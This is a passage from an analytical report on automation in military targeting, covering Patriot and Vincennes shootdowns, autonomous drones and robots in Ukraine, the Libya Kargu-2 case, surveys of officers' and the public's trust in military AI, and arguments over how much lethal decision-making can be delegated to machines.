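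*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board, by contrast, named eight contributory factors, five of which concern Patriot.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready. The batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

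According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track on 2 April. An officer at battalion level, wanting only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But a ready launcher in automatic mode fires at any track that meets the criteria, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor reached the area, switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

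The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from US Central Command. In that account, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree on whether the original track was the aircraft or interference, and on whether a person ordered the shot. Outsiders cannot settle which is right. Hawley wrote 14 years later but had studied the incident for the Army, while Central Command released only a summary.

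In Hawley's version, the safeguard failed because the officer's order had an unintended effect. In Central Command's version, people took agreement between batteries as confirmation. If each battery produced a false missile track once in 1,000 observations, and their errors were independent, both would do so at the same time only once in a million. But two batteries with the same type of radar and the same software may share a fault, in which case the second report adds almost no evidence.

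### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles in Iraq. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, hitting eight and probably the ninth. But the board found Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to that war. It would suit a heavy missile attack, whereas the nine missiles in Iraq came amid some 41,000 friendly sorties.

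With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate causes deaths. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real one, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones over the war, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The actual record was better, with two friendly aircraft hit in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But those two hits made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements.

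Testers could hardly have established in advance that the rate was no higher than one error in 20,500 sorties. Doing so with 95 percent confidence would have taken about 61,000 sorties without an error, more than the coalition flew in the whole war. The useful warnings came from near misses. The Defense Science Board noted that the transponder system had done badly in many training exercises, and Hawley recalls reports of close calls in 1991 and similar incidents in later tests. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper cautioning against the automatic mode, but the Army did not act on it.

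The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the transponder system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and an air picture shared by all units. The British recommendations included a transponder check with a controller after every take-off. By December 2004 the U.S. Army had added satellite radio links at battalion level and improved the classification software, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

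The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force withdrew the batteries' permission to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Getting approval would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, but no more of them came.

In 2017, Hawley thought the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question it, but had barely lengthened their training. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. Hawley argues that with an inadequately trained crew, such a system is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. A general had described the difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email.

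### The Vincennes: sound data, misread

More operator control helps only if operators read the data correctly. On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately throughout.

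The airliner took off from an airfield that civilians shared with the Iranian military, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator on the ship queried the airliner's transponder but left the equipment's range setting on the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the aircraft flew away from it. The reply was a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and it probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator reported an F-14. The airliner's pilots then did not answer repeated radio warnings, most likely because they were busy with air traffic control and not listening to that frequency.

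A crew member began calling out that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The captain was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and had known of the aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

| Moment | Height in the ship's records | Heights that crew members recalled |
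|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Launch, at 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 6,000 to 10,000 feet |
| Impact, at 8 nautical miles | 13,500 feet | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit the story they already believe. However, the recollections are an imperfect guide to what each person saw at the time. One supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet was actually the height of the wreck 33 seconds after impact.

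Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. In this case the system had the right height, speed and transponder code, but the crew drew the wrong conclusion from other evidence. Kahn and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they say the crew rejected a correct identification by the machine.

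The investigating officer thought that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. But an automatic rule to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that flies towards the ship and ignores warnings would have killed the same passengers. Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that they might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that height alone would have determined the captain's decision. The case is stronger evidence for better displays than for automatic firing. The large screen that the captain was watching could not show height in real time, and Crowe suggested adding a simple "ascending" or "descending" indicator.

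The investigation could correct the crew's account because the ship had recorded its data on tape. Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. That August, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry had found the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor.

### What software does in Ukraine, and what people keep

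No comparable public record exists for Ukraine, where jamming is constant. But interviews, official statements and press reports give a fairly consistent general picture of which functions software takes over.

| Function | What the software does | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Keeps a drone on course without satellite signals | The destination |
| Last stretch of flight | Holds a target after the radio link fails | Which target to attack |
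| Coordination | Keeps several drones apart and times their arrival | The mission and the launch |
| Search | Finds objects of a given type within an area | The area and the types of target |
| Interception | Aims at incoming drones and, in some systems, attacks them | Where and when the system may operate |

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief on human control in Ukraine describes full autonomy as rare. The first two functions leave most of the judgement to a person. For example, if a pilot has chosen a truck as the target and loses the video feed a few seconds before impact, the software keeps the drone pointed at that truck. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman says that such software steers by comparing camera images with stored examples, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

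Another expert interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency expects operators to remain for at least the medium term, because errors build up over a long flight. A drone whose position estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance flown will be 2 kilometres off after 200 kilometres. If it then starts searching for targets by itself, it could threaten civilians or its own side.

Search is the function that comes closest to the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes analysts who say that Ukraine launches Hornet drones towards a rough area, sometimes more than 100 miles away, where the drones find and track Russian military vehicles on their own. As with the radar-homing missile that Horowitz described, a person chooses only the area and the kind of target. But the image of a truck is much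 less distinctive than the signal from a military radar, and the analysts give no rate of mistaken attacks.

Russian forces, too, already use drones with AI against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, according to Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). But he says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

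The best-known figure on effectiveness comes from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If this is right, a unit that wants a 90 percent chance of at least one hit would need only 2 drones, at a success rate of 75 percent, instead of 15 drones at 15 percent.

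The figure did not come from a controlled comparison, and units may save the better drones for easier targets or better pilots. It also describes hitting a target, not choosing the right one. No reliable hit rates for 2026 are publicly available. An enemy who learns how the software recognises vehicles can disguise them.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled close to them in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones were used, each with its own operator. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which perhaps 10 were beyond repair.

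Yamada and Schaefer present the raid as a practical demonstration of autonomy. They write that operators assigned the tasks and launched the drones, while autonomous systems handled navigation and timing and kept the drones out of each other's way. The SBU described a smaller role for autonomy. It said some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route with the help of AI and attacked a target people had designated beforehand.

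Each drone had its own operator, so autonomy did not reduce the number of people needed during the raid itself. Its main contribution was probably as a backup if a drone lost its link to its operator. Much of the raid's success came from months of smuggling and from the bombers being parked. It is unknown how many hits depended on the software. The SBU had reason to be vague about its methods, and Yamada and Schaefer work for companies that sell autonomy.

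### Forty-five days at one position

Late in 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced that a ground robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that a person operated this single robot by remote control and that it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours.

Although the position was uncrewed, a soldier watched remotely through the robot's camera and decided when to shoot, as a soldier in the trench would have done. The robot was therefore not autonomous in any sense relevant here. It also still depended on people nearby. Servicing it every two days means about 22 visits or withdrawals in 45 days, each in view of Russian drones.

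The Cipher Brief retells the story as a "robot army" that held "positions", in the plural, although the article does mention the remote control. Visser describes a remotely operated gun that held back Russian troops along a line of attack for "several months". If these are all the same event, two careful publications have enlarged it within about a year. The original claim comes from the unit involved, and nobody has published how often, or how hard, Russian troops attacked the position.

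Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, doubts that ground robots can hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. But he says they now regularly save soldiers' lives in evacuation, resupply and mine clearance (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*).

The growth in this routine work is impressive. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) gives the figures to June, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives the August figure.

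| Month | Missions by Ukrainian ground robots |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 2,900 |
| January 2026 | More than 7,500 |
| March 2026 | More than 9,000 |
| June 2026 | 16,676, counting only supply and evacuation |
| August 2026 | More than 25,000 |

Missions by uncrewed vehicles rose more than eightfold in nine months, though the exact rate of growth is uncertain because the figures come from different counts. People steer most of these vehicles, so the increase does not measure growth in autonomy. The figures also do not show how many vehicles reached their destinations. Adoption outside Ukraine and Israel has been slow and haphazard, according to Shephard Media's *Clearer military requirements could unlock UGV market growth*.

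### What pushes Ukraine to delegate more

Jamming is the most direct reason to give a machine more authority. As an alternative, both sides also control drones through long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. A cable keeps the pilot in charge, but it limits range and ties each pilot to one drone.

Losses among operators are another pressure towards autonomy. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants first to let operators work from anywhere in the country and eventually to have fully autonomous drones. Remote operation needs better communications rather than more autonomy. It moves operators out of danger but makes the drone depend on a longer link, which gives the enemy more to disrupt.

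Ukraine is also short of soldiers. When Fedorov took office in January 2026, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men were avoiding mobilisation. Front-line units often have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. Remote control saves lives but does little to ease the shortage if every robot still needs a full-time operator. A company commander with the call sign Grek told News Anyway that robots already let fewer soldiers coordinate systems that used to need more, but he insisted that people must stay involved in decisions.

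The defenders also face large numbers of drones. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October 2026, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), or about 190 a day. Shorter-range attacks are even more frequent. The General Staff counted 7,947 in the week to 4 November, of which 722 got through, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet" drones*.

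Russia's drones are also getting faster, which leaves people less time to approve a shot. Of the more than 1,900 long-range drones that Russia launched in the last full week of November, nearly 60 percent had jet engines. Ukraine stopped about 77 percent of the jet-powered drones and 91 percent of the rest, according to the General Staff's figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. These rates cover all defences together, including jamming and crewed aircraft, so they do not measure how well the automated ones perform.

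### Approval without time to review

The Cipher Brief mainly argues that an army can formally keep a human in the loop after the conditions that made human approval meaningful have gone. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide what to attack.

Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. As with Maven's targets in Iran, whether that overwhelms the reviewers depends on how many there are. At five minutes per target, the work would take 25 people working 40 hours each, a small staff for a national army. At 20 seconds per target, two people could do it, but their approval would mean very little. The Cipher Brief doesn't report how many reviewers there are or how long they take, so it identifies a serious risk in Ukraine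 but doesn't show that the review there has already become meaningless.

Testimony from Gaza is more direct. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, often checking only that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that a program identifies targets and said that analysts must examine each one independently. The officers spoke anonymously and nobody has published the logs. Visser, citing other public reporting, writes that humans retain the authority to decide when Israeli systems recommend targets. Abraham's and Visser's descriptions could both be accurate, since an officer can have that authority and still approve a name after 20 seconds with little review.

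Official investigators confirmed that the Patriot crew in Kuwait had a full minute to decide, but the crew's approval added little protection because they had no information apart from the screen and the missing transponder reply. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that supervision of air defences assumes that operators know enough about the situation to judge it and enough about how the machine selects threats to question its choice. More time helps only when it lets operators learn more. The laboratory studies of automation bias are consistent with this.

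Requiring a person to approve each shot can also lead to deaths. Suppose 30 drones reach a city within three minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only 18 shots in that time, so 12 drones are not fired on. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor to destroy incoming drones under rules set beforehand, without a person approving each attack. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* that Ukraine's automated gun turrets have made their first interceptions.

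Delegating air defence to software is probably safer in Ukraine than it was in Iraq in 2003, when friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights, and most of what flies towards its cities at night is Russian. The targets usually have no crew, so a mistake is less likely to kill anyone in the air, although Ukrainian jets and helicopters also hunt drones and could be hit. The same interceptor and software would be much more dangerous once airliners returned, so their limits would have to change before then.

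### The failures that go unreported

In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) argues that the loss will not matter much because Ukraine is building such robots by the tens of thousands. The loss is still important evidence, because failed robot assaults are rarely reported publicly and presumably happen more often than the reports suggest.

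Selective reporting can badly distort a success rate. If half of all robot assaults succeed, and the public hears about 90 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, then for every 100 assaults it hears about 45 successes and 5 failures. The success rate would appear to be 90 percent instead of 50 percent.

Nearly everyone who supplies information has a reason to be selective. Units want equipment and recruits, and ministries want foreign money. Manufacturers use combat reports as advertising, while soldiers must hide anything that would help the enemy, including what defeats their machines. Some claims are also hard to check for practical reasons. The Third Separate Assault Brigade says that in the summer of 2025 it became the first unit to capture a position and take prisoners using only robots and drones, a claim that Kottasová and colleagues describe as hard to corroborate.

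Reports of Russia's use of AI are no better established. Colonel Yurii Cherevashchenko of Ukraine's air force believes that Russia uses AI to plan its raids, partly because drone waves so closely spaced would be difficult to coordinate otherwise. Adevărul notes that this is his own assessment and that the extent of Russian use is difficult to judge. Good human planners can also launch drones in waves, so the tactic alone does not prove that Russia uses AI.

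### Who chose the target in Libya?

The best-known claim that a machine chose to attack people concerns Libya. In March 2021 the UN's panel of experts on the country reported that, a year earlier, forces of the Tripoli government had pursued retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The government forces' weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that can circle over an area before it attacks. The panel wrote that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers around the world reported that an autonomous weapon might have killed people for the first time.

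The report does not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while choosing its own target. It mentions remotely flown combat drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 in the same sentence, without establishing which of them hit whom. The ability to attack without a link to an operator does not prove that anyone used it on that occasion. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM had a commercial reason to stress autonomy before the report, when it advertised the drone's image processing and machine learning, and legal and political reasons to deny it afterwards.

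Wreckage can identify a drone's model, and video can show it diving at a truck, but the dive looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target. The video therefore shouldn't change an estimate of how likely it is that the targeting was autonomous. The drone's software settings, radio link records and operator command logs would change that estimate. Investigators had equivalent evidence for the Vincennes. For the F/A-18, they had crews, logs and a cooperative army, but the published accounts still disagree about whether a person ordered the shot.

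The same question arises in Ukraine. In late September 2026 a jet-powered Russian drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. Ukrainian officials say Russia has fitted machine vision to its jet-powered Geran-4 drones. Without the drone's records, nobody outside Russia can tell whether a person or a program chose the locomotive as a target.

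## Surveys of officers and the public

An army that wants machines to make more decisions needs officers who will use them and, in a democracy, voters who will tolerate their use. Paul Lushenko's surveys of officers at the US Army War College are among the most relevant because they vary both the level of the decision and the amount of human oversight. Surveys of the public are mostly about weapons.

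### Support without trust

In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island, whose students include future generals and admirals. Lushenko randomly assigned the officers to five groups (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, 2023). Four groups read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a scenario that did not vary these features. All the officers then rated, from 1 to 5, their support for the technology and their trust that it would reliably perform as expected.

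Officers were most wary of strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the comparison group, and their support was 18.3 percent lower. When people oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 percent lower than in the comparison group. Tactical decisions under machine oversight received the most support, about 6.5 percent more than in the comparison group. Officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it.

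Lushenko calls this gap a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers feel obliged to back technology that their leaders consider decisive. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he discusses the same pattern with Sparrow and Henschke and says senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust".

Another, less troubling explanation is that trust concerns how well a system works, while support also depends on the alternatives. Suppose an automatic gun stops 70 percent of incoming drones, while soldiers with rifles stop 40 percent. An officer may distrust the gun because it fails three times in ten, but still want one. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

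The category of tactical decisions under machine oversight is also broad. Lushenko uses it for machines that direct soldiers, ships or aircraft in combat, but describes machine oversight in general as covering weapons that choose targets with little or no human involvement. An officer might accept a gun that chooses its own targets but refuse to take orders from software. The experiment also did not vary the limits on place, time and target that a commander could set, which are central to tactical autonomy.

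### What changes an officer's trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports another experiment from the same month and the same two colleges. It used a conjoint design, in which each person rates several imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

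Each scenario given to officers described "a large war involving the United States" in which the Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied between scenarios, including the technology's purpose, precision and effect on casualties. Lushenko converted the 1-to-5 trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.1 equals 0.4 points on the original scale.

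| Change in the imaginary system | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Use by rivals such as China or Russia | No clear effect |

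Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI far more than autonomy did. If the effects simply add up, all four improvements in the table would be needed to offset the loss of trust from the highest number of deaths. Officers trusted AI less when it caused more than about 20 civilian deaths, however much it contributed to the mission.

Maximum precision raised officers' trust slightly more than full autonomy lowered it on average. But when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes, the estimated loss of trust was 0.12. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent before trusting a strike system without a person to hold accountable. Officers in the survey could take the stated precision as fact, but in practice they would have to rely on test results.

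The officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation. Trust averaged 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for fully autonomous systems, both above the midpoint of the scale. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) summarises the results as showing that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming. That fairly describes their reservations, but average trust fell below the midpoint, to 0.47, only for systems that caused the most civilian deaths.

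The experiment is probably better evidence about tactical uses than about the strategic decisions Lushenko says it studies, because its scenarios describe a battlefield technology that may fly, collect intelligence or carry out strikes. Lushenko argues that the findings apply at every level of war and cites research on senior British officers, who weigh largely the same considerations. Neither American sample represents the whole US military.

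### Cadets and familiarity with AI

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the assumption that younger officers are more likely to trust AI because they grew up with digital technology. In the podcast, Lushenko says the research shows that cadets can be trained to trust and support machine-directed tactical operations about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions. If so, cadets may distinguish less sharply between tactical and strategic uses than the war-college officers do.

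Sparrow is wary of treating familiarity with a technology as understanding. People who grow up with it may learn that the old fears about it were unfounded, or they may stop noticing its faults. Adam Henschke, also a philosopher, adds that a survey of trust in a system does not show whether the system deserves that trust. A rise in cadets' trust would therefore be welcome only if the machines had also become more reliable.

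### Accuracy, errors and enemies

Experiments with the public show some of the same effects. Lushenko cites Kreps and colleagues (2023), who found that public support for AI rises with accuracy and falls as machines gain more control. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) found that Americans' support for fully autonomous weapons depends mostly on how error-prone the weapons are, and that misidentified targets reduce approval the most.

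Kreps and colleagues found that regulation made no difference to public support, while international regulation clearly raised officers' trust. This may be because an officer could take the blame for a machine's mistake, and Lushenko suggests that broader oversight may spread that responsibility.

The public also responds strongly to what other countries are doing. In August 2018, *Brookings survey finds divided views on artificial intelligence for warfare* (West, 2018) reported that 30 percent of 2,000 American internet users wanted AI technologies developed for warfare and 39 percent did not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45 percent wanted the United States to do so and 25 percent did not. The share who were unsure barely changed, so on balance most of the extra support must have come from people who had been opposed.

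A newer poll shows nearly the same shift. Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it, but 53 percent supported it if other nations developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) reported the results in September and said Gallup had worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit.

Rivals' use of AI changed public support but not officers' trust, probably in large part because the surveys asked different questions. An enemy's weapon may be a reason for a country to build its own, but it is poor evidence that the country's own weapon will work. One officer worried that China might already have developed ways to counter a technology it had adopted.

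### Opposition outside the United States

In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to ‘Killer Robots’* (2019) reports that 61 percent opposed their use, 22 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. Opposition was strongest in Turkey, at 78 percent, followed by South Korea and Hungary, at 74 percent each. National samples ranged from 500 to 1,000 people.

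Two thirds of the opponents, or about 40 percent of everyone asked, said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection. More than half of the opponents also worried that the weapons would be unaccountable.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinates, commissioned the poll. Human Rights Watch concluded that opposition was hardening, because a near-identical survey in January 2017 had found 56 percent opposed. But the earlier survey covered only 23 countries, so the different mix of countries may explain some of the rise. The later poll is also eight years old and predates the war in Ukraine and the spread of chatbots.

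### How the question changes the answer

The 2026 polls took place during the dispute over whether Anthropic could bar the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults on 25 February, 49 percent supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21 percent favoured deployment (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

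This helps to explain Gallup's 39 percent, because someone who wants research without deployment has no obvious answer to a question about "developing" weapons. In the February poll, support for development was 70 percent if research counts as development but only 21 percent if development implies eventual use, and a government could accurately cite either figure.

The answers on offer matter too. In the same February poll, 29 percent said companies should have to give the military full access to their technology, while 53 percent said companies should be allowed to restrict its use. Morning Consult polled another 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for an advocacy group, according to ARI's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026). This time a question asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully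 autonomous lethal weapons. The full results from ARI (2026) show these answers:

- Negotiate limits or safeguards: 41 percent
- Require the company to allow those uses: 12 percent
- Ban the company from doing business in the United States: 16 percent
- Not sure: 31 percent

Support for compelling companies was 29 percent in one poll and 12 percent in the other, less than two weeks apart. Sampling error in polls of this size is about 2 percentage points, too little to explain the gap. The March question included a compromise option and listed the uses that the company had refused. It also combined weapons with surveillance, so respondents could not object to surveillance alone. News about the dispute may have changed some minds, but the wording of the questions differs too much for the two figures to show a trend.

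Some questions do not measure approval. An item in YouGov's April poll *Technology and Society* (2026) begins, "The question is not whether AI weapons will be built". Respondents could agree because they welcome such weapons or because they fear that nobody can stop them.

Many people also answer these questions without knowing much about current practice. In a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8 percent of Americans said they had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran (Mother Jones, *Killer AI is already here*, 2026). Opinions based on so little information could change quickly after a well-publicised success or disaster.

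### Tactical and strategic uses

Officers and the public seem to favor different limits on delegation to machines. The war-college officers supported machine oversight of tactical decisions more than oversight of strategic ones. Public opposition is best documented for weapons that choose and attack targets, which is a tactical use. But none of these polls included a question about software that plans a campaign, so they cannot show whether the public would object to that more or less.

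Much of the public may care more about whether a machine kills than about the level at which it decides. Officers made this distinction too, trusting AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. A machine that reroutes a supply truck and one that picks a target may both have tactical autonomy, but a poll about "killer robots" measures attitudes only toward the second.

Henschke expects civilians to distrust an army if AI makes its strategic decisions, even if the army obeys the laws of war. This prediction is not a survey result, but researchers could test it by giving the public the same scenarios that Lushenko gave officers.

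### Stated trust and reliance under pressure

People's stated views on AI are a poor guide to how they use its advice. Kahn and colleagues measured both in their aircraft-identification experiment. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, West Point cadets averaged 0.61 and the comparable public sample averaged 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public sample did. Across the two groups, beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who would follow a wrong recommendation, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest link.

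Cadets and the public also differed in ways that the similar averages don't show. Among the public, agreement that AI is more accurate than people exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement exceeded agreement by 6.9 points. Cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers. A single trust score can therefore combine enthusiasm for the technology with caution about its output, and caution is probably more useful than enthusiasm to someone who has to check a target.

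Pressure could weaken the link further. Lushenko acknowledges that the conjoint survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. An essay in the Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), predicts that overloaded officers will bundle decisions together, defer too much to AI and change its settings without permission. The essay provides no measurements, but part of its argument follows from the time available, as with the approval of targets in Iran and Ukraine. An officer who must answer more recommendations than there is time to review cannot check them all carefully, even after rating their trust in AI at 1 out of 5.

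## Arguments over how much a machine should decide

Surveys can show which uses of autonomy people accept, but not whether they are right to accept them. Some argue that a person must make every lethal decision. Others would let a commander delegate the decision to a machine within limits, as long as the commander stays responsible. Still others would ban some or all autonomous weapons, however careful the commander is.

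Suppose a commander wants to send an armed drone over a valley for two hours to destroy rocket launchers, and expects jamming to cut the radio link. The drone cannot go if a person must approve every shot, but it can if delegation is acceptable and the commander has set suitable limits. Supporters of prohibition would ask whether anyone can foresee what the drone will hit, and whether it might attack people.

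### A person for every lethal decision

Visser gives four reasons for keeping a person as the final decision-maker. Software can collect data, but deciding what matters most depends on context, including politics and personalities. Whether to strike depends on intent, which machines cannot supply. A person at the controls can still exercise judgement when events move quickly. And people react in unexpected ways, producing "micro-doses of chaos" that a force can exploit.

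The points about priorities and intent are convincing, but a commander can settle both before the drone takes off. These points therefore support human command more than human approval of each shot. Unexpected reactions can also do harm, as they did aboard the Vincennes. Visser writes that a person still controls lethal machines "either through programming or direct input". If programming counts as control, even a drone that nobody can contact has a human decision-maker, and Visser's position is hard to distinguish from delegation within limits.

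The law of war provides a stronger argument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and that the judgement depends on context. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them remains protected from attack, while one who is helping the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may also look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A person watching has some chance of telling the difference, but a weapon that matches shapes or heat against a stored profile has very little. This claim applies to a particular kind of weapon, though, and better software could weaken it.

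Some scholars conclude that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, attribute this view to the philosopher Peter Asaro, among others. But someone who approves an attack by reflex, pressing a button when a light comes on, has not judged the attack and is not in control of it. The view must therefore also require that the person has enough time and independent information to refuse. An army that met this requirement would probably have to attack far fewer targets, which many supporters of the view would welcome.

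### Delegating control while keeping command

Joey Gagnard, a columnist, defends delegation in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*. Gagnard divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and argues that a commander can hand control to a machine while remaining responsible for everything it does. The commander might authorize the machine only to search an area or, where there are no civilians, to destroy any target in it. Delegation can let an army keep up constant pressure and expose fewer of its own soldiers. Arkin and Sukhatme add that if one soldier can do the work of many, a country may be able to avoid conscription.

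Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, an American think tank, proposes in Blaze Media that commanders set limits on machines using the weapons control statuses they already use for air defence. The status would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from bystanders. A machine might fire fairly freely at warships in the Taiwan Strait but need approval for every shot in central Tehran. He argues that we already trust commanders to set these statuses for human crews, so distrust of commanders is not a reason to reject the same system for machines.

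This approach resembles how commanders already delegate to people, and it allows more human control where civilians are in greater danger. But it assumes that the commander has correctly judged how clear the area is of civilians, and that this won't change. A strait where two navies are fighting may still contain merchant ships, and an airliner approached the USS Vincennes while it was fighting gunboats.

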